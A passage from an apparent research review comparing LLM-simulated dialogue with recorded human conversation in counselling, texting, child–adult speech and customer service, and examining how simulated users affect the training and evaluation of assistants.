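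The same concern applies to the five experiments in Park and colleagues' study, whose original papers date from 2015 to 2017, long before Claude Opus 5.5. A model that had learned only the direction of each result might produce the same pattern as the agents, whose effects mostly went the right way but were far too large. Both dictator games also took place years before the models that simulated them, and stating the year in the prompt could have helped a model recall the published findings. However, recall alone is unlikely to explain the match in those games, because trait-list personas had the same year in their prompts and matched the human results less well.

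Predictions about individuals are less exposed to this problem. No published paper contains Nora's answers, and the researchers kept the interviews private. Published survey results could still show a model the most common answer to each question, which is another reason to compare the model with the 59.3% it would achieve by always giving that answer. The data behind the Columbia twins, by contrast, are public, and people had downloaded the original set about 15,000 times. Future models trained on these files may predict these people's answers more accurately without being any better at simulating anyone else.

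## Comparisons with recorded human conversations

Recordings of real conversations are a more direct check on simulated dialogue than surveys or experiments, because they show what people say to each other, how they reply and when they stop. Recordings of close relationships are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from other settings, such as chats between young adults, counselling, and children's talk with their parents.

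### Three ways to compare dialogue

The simplest way to compare simulated and recorded conversations is to count features in each collection, or *corpus*, such as words per turn, spelling mistakes, questions or expressions of anger, and see whether the counts match.

Another method is to train a classifier to distinguish human dialogue from simulated dialogue, as *The Silicon Society Cookbook* did with social media discussions. If the classifier does no better than chance on new examples, it has found no difference. Kang's dissertation describes a variant by Naous and colleagues, who scored simulated users with Pangram, software that detects AI-written text. A classifier can detect differences that researchers didn't think to measure. But its score doesn't show what those differences are, and it may have learned something as trivial as the absence of typing errors.

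The remaining method measures how one speaker's turn affects the next. Suppose a researcher has eight exchanges from recorded calls between estranged siblings and eight from simulated calls. In both sets, the brother apologises four times and jokes four times.

| | Sister softens after an apology | Sister softens after a joke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
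| Simulated calls | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

The recordings and the simulation contain the same number of apologies, jokes and softer replies. In the recordings, however, the sister is three times as likely to soften after her brother's apologies as after his jokes, while in the simulation she is equally likely to soften after either. A classifier given only single lines would miss this difference. Given each line together with the reply, it could tell whether a single exchange was recorded or simulated at most 62.5% of the time.

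*Mutual information* expresses the difference as a number. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In this example, one bit would be enough to predict the sister's reaction perfectly. The brother's line provides 0.19 bits in the recordings and none in the simulation.

### Ten people texting for three weeks

For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) collected some of the longest recorded conversations available. They recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25 and had each chat with two of the others on a messaging app, which produced ten conversations. Eight ran for 21 days and two for 16. The researchers compared these conversations with LoCoMo, a 2024 corpus in which language models with assigned personas play two people who chat over many sessions.

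The human chats were full of typing errors and slang, and their timing was uneven. The median reply took just over two minutes, but one took almost 28 hours. People sent an average of 2.3 messages in a row before their partner answered, though one person sent 68.

Lee and colleagues compared emotions using software trained on tweets, which labeled each message as showing anger, fear, joy or one of eight other emotions. GPT-4o-mini scored the messages for empathy from 0 to 6. The simulated speakers showed a narrower range of emotions than the human speakers and much more empathy, even on unhappy subjects. They also differed less from one another. The human averages for empathy ranged from 0.87 to 3.53, so a simulation in which everyone is highly empathetic leaves out many ordinary people.

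The researchers also report that simulated speakers often start out intimate, while real ones build intimacy gradually. Their detailed figures only weakly support the claim about real speakers. In 16 measurements, one for each speaker in eight of the conversations, intimacy rose over time in five, fell in ten and stayed flat in one, and all the changes were tiny. The simulated chats may still start out unrealistically intimate, but these data don't show that real acquaintances steadily grow closer over three weeks.

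People also behaved differently with different partners. One participant asked a follow-up question or checked their understanding in 27% of messages to one partner and 15% of messages to the other. Another participant did so in 4% and 5% of messages. The simulated speakers differed very little from one another, even though each had a distinct persona. A relationship backstory should therefore change how a simulated person talks, as well as what they know about the other person.

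Ten young people, eight of them students, can't represent adults in general. They were also strangers. The researchers paid them, required at least 50 messages a day, told them to mention times and places, and allowed them to make things up. The chats show how young strangers get acquainted when asked to, which may be quite different from how old friends or siblings text. Older models produced LoCoMo, so current ones might do better or worse.

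### Predicting a person's next message

Lee and colleagues then tested whether a model could write the next message as a particular participant. They gave it the conversation so far, with or without first fine-tuning it on that person's messages to their other partner. A message counts as reflective if the writer describes their own feelings or reasons.

| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
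|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Similarity in meaning (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Matches on whether the message is reflective | 62% | 77% |
| Matches on whether it asks a follow-up or checks understanding | 40% | 62% |
| Matches on emotion | 43% | 46% |
| Average error in empathy | 1.80 | 1.24 |

Fine-tuning brought the model closer to the person's style but not to what the person said. The differences in content were not statistically significant. Giving the model more of the earlier conversation did not help either.

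The improvement in style looks smaller when compared with a simple baseline. In the conversations that the researchers list in detail, only about 8% of messages were reflective and 23% asked a follow-up or checked understanding. Always predicting that a message would not be reflective would be right about 92% of the time, and always predicting that it would not ask a follow-up or check understanding would be right about 77% of the time. Both figures are higher than the fine-tuned model's. The model evidently still reflected on its feelings and asked questions too often.

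The failure to match content is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well a person could do. An earlier study, *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), included a human comparison. The researchers created 100,000 pairs of real and simulated dialogues from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The simulator was given a person's opening message and the chatbot's answer, and wrote the person's next message. In the main test, the researchers used nine models and dozens of prompts, and compared the results with the real messages on 21 measures. Twelve people attempted the same task.

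The match was weak even for the best combination of model and prompt. But the twelve people did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style, and clearly beat them only on sentence structure. Much of what someone says next is unpredictable, so a low content score does not prove that a simulation is bad.

People were much better than the models at judging when a conversation would end. The models continued it in 87% to 99% of cases and predicted endings less accurately than a coin toss. The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Simulations were also more accurate for people who already wrote like a language model, so they were least accurate for people with the most distinctive writing.

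### Missing fragments and overly similar replies

Language models can match the vocabulary of real conversations fairly easily. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, Bunzeck and Padovani (2026) compared transcripts of real children and adults with TinyDialogues, a set of conversations GPT-4 wrote for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. The variety of words was similar, and in both sets the words became less concrete with age.

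The sentences were very different. A fragment is an utterance with no verb phrase, such as "the red one", and a complex utterance has at least two verb phrases. The last column shows how similar in meaning each turn was to the one before it.

| | Fragments | Complex utterances | Similarity of adjacent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers with adults, real | 46% | 9% | 0.30 |
| Age 2, simulated | 30% | 51% | 0.49 |
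| Children over 3 with adults, real | 39% | 14% | 0.26 |
| Age 5, simulated | 5% | 66% | 0.46 |
| Adults with each other, real | 38% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Age 15, simulated | 1% | 83% | 0.38 |

As the simulated child got older, the dialogue moved towards written prose rather than adult speech, whereas real adults spoke in fragments more than a third of the time. The simulated children also made far fewer grammatical mistakes from the age of five. These are early results, and the age groups match only roughly because the researchers had no recordings of 15-year-olds talking to adults.

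Adjacent turns in simulated conversations may be similar partly because they lack fragments. A reply such as "mm" or "what?" has little meaning to compare with the previous sentence, while two complete sentences on the same subject will share a good deal. The similarity also fits the common complaint that simulated speakers restate what they have just heard.

A reply can closely resemble the previous turn without being affected by it. If a counsellor says that a week sounds exhausting and the client agrees that it was, the turns are very similar, but the client might have felt the same whatever the counsellor had said. Research on counselling measures the effect of a turn on the reply separately from the similarity between them.

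### Counselling with a plausible ending

In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten counselling corpora in English and Chinese. Their human reference was ESConv, which contains 1,300 text conversations between people with a problem and trained peer supporters. Other corpora were fully simulated or only partly human, including one in which a model rewrote the clients' lines but the real counsellors' lines were kept. The researchers also generated 2,050 new dialogues with several models.

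In ESConv, 95% of clients began in a negative mood and 67% ended in a positive one. Some simulations came reasonably close, but the share of positive endings ranged from 7% to 88%. The instructions given to the model explain much of this variation. In CACTUS, where the model was given a more hopeful thought to steer each client towards, 78% of clients ended in a positive mood. In PsychEval, the model was told to portray changeable emotions, and its clients' moods changed more often than real clients' did.

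To measure how turns affect each other, Gong and colleagues had a language model label each counsellor turn with a strategy, such as asking a question or offering reassurance, and each client turn with low, medium or high distress. They then calculated

I(X_t ; Y_(t+1) | Y_t) = H(Y_(t+1) | Y_t) − H(Y_(t+1) | Y_t, X_t)

Here X_t is the counsellor's strategy, and Y_t and Y_(t+1) are the client's distress immediately before and after it. H measures uncertainty in bits. The result is how much knowing the strategy reduces uncertainty about the client's distress after it, when the distress before it is already known.

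If clients always improve near the end of a conversation, and counsellors always make suggestions then, the suggestions will seem to help even if they have no effect. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the counsellor's turns among moments when clients were equally distressed and the conversation had reached the same fifth of its length. They then subtracted any link that remained.

After this correction, the counsellor's strategy provided 0.039 bits of information about the client's next reaction in ESConv, and significantly less in six of the eight simulated corpora. The counsellor's emotion provided significantly less in all eight than in ESConv. The figures are small even for people, since three equally likely levels of distress would involve 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so most of a client's next reaction depends on other things. The link also may not be causal, because a good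 counsellor may offer a suggestion only when the client already seems ready for one.

The results also depend on which human conversations are used for comparison. Peer supporters talked about their own lives in 12% of turns, compared with at most 2.5% in the simulations, but professional norms discourage counsellors from doing this. Demonstration sessions performed by people also differed significantly from ESConv in how distress rose and fell, so a difference from ESConv does not by itself show that dialogue is artificial. Repeating the analysis on recordings of clinicians would show which gaps remain.

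*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compares simulated counselling sessions with sessions involving human clients. The human clients' messages got longer as they opened up and shorter again towards the end. Simulated clients wrote most at the start and gradually less, because they described their whole problem immediately. They also gave fewer short answers, expressed more positive emotion and asked for advice more readily. Trained counsellors played the clients in one of the human corpora, so part of the comparison is with acted clients. But message length rose and fell similarly in another corpus, which was transcribed from counselling videos.

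### What prompts and plans can fix

Gong and colleagues also tried to close the gaps by describing the missing behaviour in the prompt. For each gap, they had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with added instructions. Recovery begins when a client first reaches a clearly positive state, and its timing is measured from 0 at the start of the conversation to 1 at the end.

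| | Original prompt | Added instructions | ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end positively | 53% | 58% | 67% |
| When recovery begins | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Evenness of counsellor strategies (1 = all used equally) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Information from counsellor's strategy (bits) | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Information from counsellor's emotion (bits) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
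| Average change in distress after a counsellor turn | −0.009 | −0.009 | −0.041 |

The instructions moved the overall course of the conversation part of the way towards the human pattern, but they hardly changed how the client responded from one turn to the next. A writer can follow an instruction to delay recovery just by tracking how much of the conversation is left, but responding to a counsellor requires a fresh judgement at every turn. The problem persisted in newer models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the added instructions closed less than 15% of the gap on each of the last three measures in the table.

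In these tests, one model wrote both sides of the conversation. The link between turns was also weak in the corpora that used separate models for client and counsellor, even though neither model had access to the other's replies in advance. The two speakers in those corpora often followed a shared schedule of stages.

Qi and Inaba give the model a more detailed plan, learned from human conversations. They took 1,006 Japanese role-play sessions between trained counsellors and labelled every turn with a *dialogue act*, such as an open question, a short answer or resistance. They had a model condense each session into a brief Chinese dialogue, then trained a small model to predict the original session's sequence of acts from the brief version. Given a short simulated dialogue, this planner produces a sequence of acts, and another model writes a full-length session that loosely follows the sequence.

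Two LLM judges scored the sessions from 0 to 5 on completeness, the counsellor's skill and the client's engagement. Sessions produced by only asking a model to lengthen the dialogue averaged 2.43, and those produced with the planner averaged 4.24. Sessions that used a plan made for a different conversation averaged 3.41, so more than half of the improvement came from having any humanlike sequence of acts. Three psychology students preferred the planned sessions to the short originals in 71% to 76% of comparisons. When they compared planned sessions with dialogues from a professional counselling book, they preferred the book 46% of the time and the planned session 28%, with the rest tied.

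The book dialogues are probably tidier than real sessions, so the simulation's worse results against them do not show how far it is from reality. Qi and Inaba also judged the quality of the sessions, not whether clients' reactions depended on what counsellors said. A plan fixes both speakers' acts in advance, so it could easily make the conversation look more human while leaving the turns as weakly connected as before.

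### Matching the mix of people in a corpus

A model may write a thousand believable users who all explain themselves politely and at length, although many real users type brief commands or give up after one mistake. *Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GroupPersona, a method that labels each conversation in a reference corpus on 12 kinds of behaviour, such as politeness, persistence and reaction to errors. It then groups conversations with similar behaviour and generates new users from each group in proportion to its size.

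They measured the mismatch with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Averaged over four reference corpora, GroupPersona scored 0.177. The best of seven other methods, the faithful-persona method of Jandaghi and colleagues, scored 0.234. Two samples from the same reference corpus differed by only 0.026, so GroupPersona closed about a quarter of the gap between the best other method and that baseline.

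This average overstates the result for human dialogue. A language model had rewritten two of the four reference corpora, while the other two stayed close to the original human text. The score improved from 0.232 to 0.148 on one of those two, but on the other it was 0.156, no better than the best existing method.

Liu and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate the quality of the conversations. The reference conversations scored 6.9 out of 10, GroupPersona scored 7.5, and most of the other methods that assigned personas scored above 8. Developers often discard simulated dialogues with low quality scores, but these results suggest that doing so could remove the ones most like real conversation.

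### What human conversation data adds

Prompts and plans don't remove the model's writing habits. Kang tested whether base models avoid these habits. The reasoning version of Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of about 3 on its own Reddit comments and 86 on human ones, so its comments are evidently far more uniform than what people write. The base version had a lower perplexity on human comments than on its own.

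Kang also used *MAUVE*, which groups human and simulated utterances by meaning and compares how the two sets are distributed across the groups. The score falls when a simulator omits things that people say or says things that people rarely say. A score of 1 means that the two sets are indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, and instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower.

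This result is impressive, but MAUVE in effect counts features of each utterance separately, so shuffling a model's replies among different conversations would not change its score. Kang's test of dialogue acts takes order into account. It uses MultiWOZ, a corpus of people making enquiries and bookings, and compares how often each act or sequence of three acts occurs. Again, a score of 0 would be a perfect match.

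| | Single acts | Sequences of three acts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small, base | 0.181 | 0.330 |
| Mistral-Small, instruction-tuned | 0.195 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.119 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.180 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning version | 0.184 | 0.389 |
| Tandem | 0.088 | 0.280 |

The base models' advantage on sequences of acts is small in one model family, clear in another and absent in Qwen2.5. All the models match single acts better than sequences, partly because each sequence is rarer and so harder to estimate. It is also unclear how low the scores could go, because there is no comparison between two samples of human dialogue.

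The best results came from a *tandem*, in which a base model writes several possible replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one without changing it. The tandem scored almost the same on MAUVE as the base models. Kang and colleagues propose it as a way to keep base models on topic. Assistant training does not seem to impair a model's ability to choose between replies.

Further training on human conversations can also help, and the starting model matters. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models specifically to play users. Those built on base models were generally better than those built on instruction-tuned models at ending conversations, revealing a request bit by bit and writing in a human style, and about as good at keeping to their role. None of the prompts in the older WildChat study had reliably got models to end conversations.

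A small amount of human data can correct the form of simulated speech. Bunzeck and Padovani fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on about 5% of the training examples they had made from real child–adult transcripts. In 250 new dialogues, 39% of the model's utterances were fragments and 9% were complex, close to the figures for real young children. They have not yet tested whether the dialogues make sense or change appropriately with the child's age.

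None of these studies shows that training on human dialogue makes one speaker respond to the other as a person would. Fine-tuning improved fragments, style and endings, while the counselling study measured responsiveness but changed only the prompts. Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning a base model on part of ESConv, having it write new conversations, and comparing their turn-by-turn information with that of the rest of ESConv.

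## What happens when other AI systems are trained or tested on simulated dialogue

Simulated dialogue can be useful for training or testing a chatbot even if it differs from human dialogue. Developers who train a chatbot on it want the chatbot to work well with people, and those who use it for testing want the results to predict how people will judge the chatbot. Researchers can measure both directly, but they need human participants or transcripts, an expense most developers hoped to avoid.

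### A loop that selects its own examples

Early work judged synthetic training data mainly by the quality of the dialogues themselves. Jandaghi and colleagues started their 2023 dataset, Synthetic-Persona-Chat, with the persona sentences in PersonaChat. Software grouped the sentences by topic, and a language model wrote a question for each group, such as what the person does for a living. The model then added more questions, bringing the total to 188, and answered them to produce 5,000 persona sentences. The software combined these into profiles of five sentences that did not contradict or repeat each other, then paired profiles that shared more than two topics.

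A *generator* model then wrote the dialogues and a *critic* selected them, in a loop with four steps:

1. The generator reads five example dialogues and writes several candidates for a new pair of profiles.
2. The critic discards candidates that contradict a profile or contain toxic language.
3. It compares the remaining candidates two at a time on qualities such as depth, and a majority vote picks the best.
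4. The winning dialogue joins the examples for the next round.

In Turing-test comparisons with PersonaChat's human dialogues, the synthetic dialogues' loss rate fell from 17.2% to 8.8% over three rounds. This is evidence that the dialogues became more believable, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on them would talk better with people. The loop could also narrow the data, because each round imitates the dialogues the critic selected in the round before. Judging by the quality scores in Liu and colleagues' study, it may also discard the most humanlike candidates.

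### Learning attachment styles from simulated interviews

Training a system on simulated people and testing it on real ones is more informative. *Chatting Up Attachment* (Soares, McCurdy and colleagues, 2024) did this with *attachment styles*, the patterns in how people form close bonds. People with a secure style are comfortable with closeness, avoidant people keep their distance, and preoccupied people fear abandonment. Clinicians identify a person's style with the Adult Attachment Interview, which asks about childhood and parents.

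The researchers had GPT-4 invent 60 people, each with a profile and ten childhood memories, and assigned 20 of them to each of three attachment styles. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus then played these people in interviews of 19 questions. Software converted each answer into an embedding and averaged the embeddings for each interview. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the attachment style from these averages, then tested the classifiers on transcripts from nine young adults. Clinicians had classified four of the nine as avoidant, three as preoccupied and two as secure.

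The embeddings of the simulated interviews were noticeably different from those of the human ones, whatever the style. To correct this, the researchers used 17 more human transcripts that no clinician had classified. If *s* is the average embedding of the simulated interviews and *u* the average of these 17, each simulated interview *x* becomes

x′ = x + (u − s)

This shifts all the simulated interviews towards the human ones without changing how the simulated interviews differ from each other. The table shows the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks someone who has a given style above someone who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

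| Training data | Logistic regression, version 1 | Logistic regression, version 2 | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcripts | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 interviews | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 interviews, shifted | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Claude interviews | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Claude interviews, shifted | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

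The simulated interviews did better than the human transcripts in six of eight comparisons after the shift, but in only one before it.

The study shows that simulated interviews contain some information about real attachment styles, but nine people are far too few to show that they are as useful as the same number of human interviews. Only two of the nine people were secure, so the AUC for the secure style depends on 14 pairs, and changing the order of one pair moves it by 0.07. The human transcripts were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to train on the other eight people to test on each person. When that person was secure, only one secure example remained for training.

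Adding more simulated interviews stopped helping after the first few for each attachment style. Soares and colleagues think this is because the simulated people were too easy to classify. A real avoidant person might talk warmly about a grandmother or be unusually open that day, while a model told to be avoidant shows it more consistently. The GPT-4 interviews within each style had cosine similarities of roughly 0.95 to 0.98. The prompt for the childhood memories also required traumatic events such as abuse, death or severe illness, so the simulated people had more uniformly painful childhoods than a real sample would.

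### Whether a more realistic user trains a better assistant

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* provides stronger evidence about training, because the assistants it compares differ only in the simulated user they were trained with. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Qwen assistant with 3 billion parameters. Each copy held conversations of up to five exchanges with one simulator, and two LLM judges scored the conversations to provide the reward.

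Three of the simulators used a chat model told to play a user. One had only basic instructions, another began with a real person's opening message, and the third had a short persona, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. The fourth was the same chat model fine-tuned on messages people wrote in WildChat. The table shows how the assistants did on WildBench, where LLM judges check each reply to 1,024 real user requests against a list of requirements.

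| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Basic instructions | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

WildBench's requests and the fine-tuned simulator's training data both come from WildChat, so this comparison may favour that simulator. The researchers therefore also had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the basic simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the basic simulator's assistant. The participants did not try the assistant trained with personas, so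 the evidence that personas help comes only from LLM judges.

After training with the basic simulator, the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people saw no improvement. A developer who relied on that simulator would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the training. In conversations with the fine-tuned simulator, the same assistant scored 72.9, while an assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. The basic simulator's replies were predictable and cooperative, and the assistant had learned little about handling anyone else.

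Training with a larger fine-tuned user simulator improved the assistants, which met 60.7% of WildBench requirements with the 7-billion-parameter version and 64.8% with the 32-billion-parameter version. Using a larger chat model as the simulated user did not significantly help, perhaps because it writes more fluently without sounding more like a user.

The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing, where the fine-tuned one led the basic one by 12.9 percentage points. The two did not differ significantly in maths or coding, where the right answer depends less on the user. Advice about a family quarrel is probably closer to creative writing, but the study did not test it. The study also trained only small assistants, which may have had more to learn from realistic users than the best current models do.

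### Mixing human and simulated text, and the loss of variety

A small amount of human text can improve systems trained on simulated dialogue. Starting simulated conversations with a real person's message produced a better assistant, and 17 unclassified transcripts were enough to improve the attachment classifiers.

Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, mixed human and synthetic text on a much larger scale. They created about 740,000 personas that specify how a person types, including punctuation, abbreviations, emoji and common mistakes. A model then rewrote the user's messages in existing conversations to fit a persona, without changing the request, and another step produced new assistant replies. This produced 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages, 58% of them based on real WildChat conversations and the rest on synthetic datasets.

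Rewriting with personas made synthetic messages more varied in style and closer to the way people type, but it made real messages somewhat less varied. A developer who applies personas to human text may therefore lose some of the variety that made it valuable. The rewritten messages also contained more emoji than real ones.

The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on different versions of the same conversations. The models trained on the rewritten conversations did about as well on tests of ability as those trained on the originals, except on a set of maths problems. Their replies scored better at equal length in an evaluation on real users' requests, and they adapted their style more to the user. When the researchers rewrote only the user's messages and kept the assistant's original replies, the resulting model followed instructions less well, apparently because those replies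 no longer fit what the user wrote.

Training on human messages can reduce variety too. In *AutoSim*, a study of simulated search users, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) fine-tuned a small model on real search messages. The model's messages matched the human ones in length and differed from each other as much as human messages do, but its vocabulary was narrower. It scored 0.54 on a measure of how many two-word combinations are distinct, compared with 0.84 for people.

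Lost variety matters most for uncommon behaviour. If 3% of real customers swear at an assistant but no simulated customer does, the training data will contain no examples of such customers, yet its average quality will look just as good. None of these studies varied the proportion of human to simulated dialogue while keeping everything else the same, so a developer can't use them to work out how much simulated dialogue is too much.

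### Customers who are too easy to serve

Simulated users can also make a finished system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this with τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change records, and it succeeds at a task if the final database is correct. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators as the customers and the same agent, GPT-5.2.

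The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching as much as 77.8%. The table below shows how GPT-4o behaved as a customer.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to provide everything the agent needed at once. A real customer might mention only a return and a first name, while a simulated one gives a full name, email address, order number and date, so the agent doesn't have to work out what is missing. When something goes wrong, real customers are more likely to complain that the agent is being ridiculous, whereas simulated ones often politely suggest another solution.

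These differences plausibly explain the higher success rate, but the researchers did not change them one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes. Some may lower it. GPT-4o's extra uncertainty, for example, should make its requests harder to understand.

Four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or characters produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following the task instructions, not to realism. One of them, UserLM-8b, sometimes opened the conversation by claiming to be the customer service agent. A success rate near the human one is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is realistic, since the effects of excessive cooperation and confusion about the task could cancel out.

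Simulated customers also rated the service more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how humanlike people found the agent by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall rating was too high by 18%. The automatic database check did not match people's opinions either. People considered 70.6% of the tasks that failed the check successful, and 33% of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements arise because the check cannot distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. A developer who matched the human success rate exactly would still not know whether customers were satisfied.

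Describing human behaviour in the prompt did not solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some of the model's habits became more humanlike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates moved further from those of real people.

### A wrong score and a wrong ranking

A test that inflates scores may still show which system is better. Suppose a company tests two assistants with people and with two simulators, and measures the share of tasks each assistant completes.

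| | People | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 75% | 52% |
| Assistant B | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Average | 55% | 70% | 55% |

Simulator 1 adds 15 points to both scores. It correctly shows that A is better, but a company that requires a 70% success rate would wrongly launch A. Simulator 2 has exactly the right average but ranks the wrong assistant higher. This could happen if A's strength is asking for missing details and the simulated users never leave any out.

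Zhou and colleagues compared people and simulators using only one agent, so their main result shows that simulators inflate scores, but not whether they rank agents correctly. The training experiment provides some evidence on rankings. The basic simulator scored two assistants almost identically, at 88.5 and 88.7, although people preferred one of them in 57.3% of comparisons. It also showed a 20-point improvement over the original assistant where people saw none.

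Zerhoudi and colleagues tested both kinds of error in conversational search, in which a user looks for information through a series of messages. For the ranking, a language model playing the user judged the passages that 12 search systems had found. The researchers compared its ranking with one based on official human assessments, using *Kendall's τ*:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

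The model's ranking of the twelve systems had a Kendall's τ of 0.66 on the 2023 data and 0.91 on the 2024 and 2025 data, which means it put about 55 and 63 of the 66 pairs of systems in the right order, respectively. On the six systems closest in quality, τ was only 0.33 in 2023 and 0.87 in 2024. Removing the persona did not make the rankings worse, so the result depended on the model's ability to judge relevance rather than on its imitation of a user.

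The scores were much less reliable when the simulated user wrote the search messages. On the 2024 data, real users' messages produced an average search quality of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a prompted simulator's messages produced 0.15. A company with a minimum standard of 0.05 would therefore have approved a system that fell below it with real users. Real users' messages found nothing relevant in 86% of cases, and in 57% of those cases the simulator's message found something. The simulator's scores were about right on an easier set of searches from 2023, so the error was larger on the harder searches, where the system most needed improvement.

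Prompted simulators write longer messages than people, but length was not the main cause of their overestimates of quality, since a simulator told to be brief still overestimated it by 0.087. The fine-tuned simulator scored 0.03, close to the human figure. Its training and the comparison both used messages written by the organisers of a search competition, who may not search exactly as the public does.

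The ranking depended on judging passages and the inflated score on writing messages, so this study does not show that a simulator with unrealistic messages will still rank systems correctly. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cite a finding that changing only the model that plays the user can move an agent's success rate by about nine percentage points, which means scores from different simulators are not comparable. They cite another finding that a simulator's ability to pass for human does little to predict whether it will rank systems correctly.

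A test can also consist entirely of conversations written in advance. For *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote more than 180 histories of conversations between 20 invented users and a chatbot. The test checks whether a model remembers, for instance, that a user gave up pizza because of a gluten allergy. Three annotators checked 90 of about 6,000 questions and judged the intended answer to be the best one 90% of the time. The questions can show whether a model keeps track of facts in a long conversation. But GPT-4o had to include every planned event and then look for any it had missed, so these users reveal their changes of mind more completely than many real people would.

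### Many simulators with the same habits

Testing with several simulators helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with WildChat users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. For 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations, a language model described how the user made requests, responded, gave background information and wrote. The researchers used software to group similar descriptions, then compared how often real and simulated users appeared in each group. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is closer).

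| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Every simulator differed from real users much more than real users differed from each other. In coding conversations, Gemini often failed to reproduce users who wrote tersely, gave orders and treated the conversation as a transaction. It produced too many greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks.

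Many simulators were closer to each other than to people. The divergence was below 0.10 for 30% of pairs of simulators, and models from the same family were especially similar. Combining two simulators sometimes helped slightly, mainly when they behaved differently. If an assistant does well with five chat models playing users, that may be little stronger evidence than doing well with one.

A simulator can also be realistic for one purpose and poor for another. UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing tasks, partly because its training data overlapped with the test data. HumanLM-opinion, another specialised simulator, almost matched Gemini on coding. Customer service requires a simulator to follow complicated instructions, about a flight booking for example, as well as write like a user. On Zhou and colleagues' realism index for customer service, which covers behaviour, task outcomes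 and ratings, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100 and HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9. The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

### Safety tests and models that recognise them

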